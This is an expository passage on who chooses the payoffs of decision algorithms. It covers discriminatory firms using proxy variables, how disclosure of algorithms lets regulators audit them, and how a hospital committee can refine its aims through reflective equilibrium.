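The people who choose the payoffs often don't live with the results. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the cut-offs in criminal justice tools come from developers, government agencies or both. Companies built the most widely used tools for many places, so the tools don't reflect the preferences of any one place. Agencies that buy a tool often can't tell whether it solves the right problem, and regulators don't demand the kind of trials they require for new medicines.

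Rambachan and colleagues study what a regulator can do when private firms choose the payoffs and some firms discriminate. In their model, a discriminatory firm gives less weight to the output of workers from a disadvantaged group. The regulator doesn't know which firms discriminate or which facts about applicants predict good work, and it can only bar firms from using certain facts.

If the regulator bans the use of group membership, a discriminatory firm will look for substitutes. It might favour applicants who played lacrosse, because few members of the disadvantaged group did, and claim that lacrosse players make good employees. If the regulator bans the use of lacrosse too, an honest firm may lose a useful predictor. Allowing more facts makes honest firms more accurate but gives discriminatory firms more ways to exclude people, so some discrimination always remains in the model.

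Algorithms change this if firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. The regulator can then check whether lacrosse predicts output, and can let firms use every characteristic that does. Firms that face the same relationship between applicants' characteristics and output must make the same choices, whatever their private preferences. In the model, there is less discrimination than when humans alone make the decisions.

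This depends on the strong assumptions that applicants with the same relevant characteristics are equally productive on average in both groups, and that the regulator wants exactly what an honest firm wants. The model's treatment of regulation also ignores the difference between the label and the true outcome. If managers give lacrosse players better reviews because they like them, playing lacrosse will predict better reviews, and an audit that relied on the reviews would approve lacrosse as a predictor. Disclosure shows a regulator which payoffs a firm has used, but the regulator still has to decide whether they are the right ones.

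An adopter can also use an algorithm to work out its own aims. Suppose a hospital committee decides to offer extra care to the patients who would gain the most years of life. A developer ranks some real cases by this rule, and the committee sees that an eighty-year-old in severe pain comes last because the care would relieve her pain without prolonging her life. The committee can accept the ranking, or it can add pain to the rule and look at a new set of cases. Philosophers call the end point of this process reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's general principles agree with their judgements about particular cases.

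The process can uncover payoffs that nobody would have listed. But it can also make a prejudice look like a considered principle, and it leaves out the patients unless they have seats on the committee. The ranking may also influence the people checking it. Cowgill's screeners agreed with the algorithm much more often when they knew what it had chosen, so the committee should judge each case before it sees the ranking.
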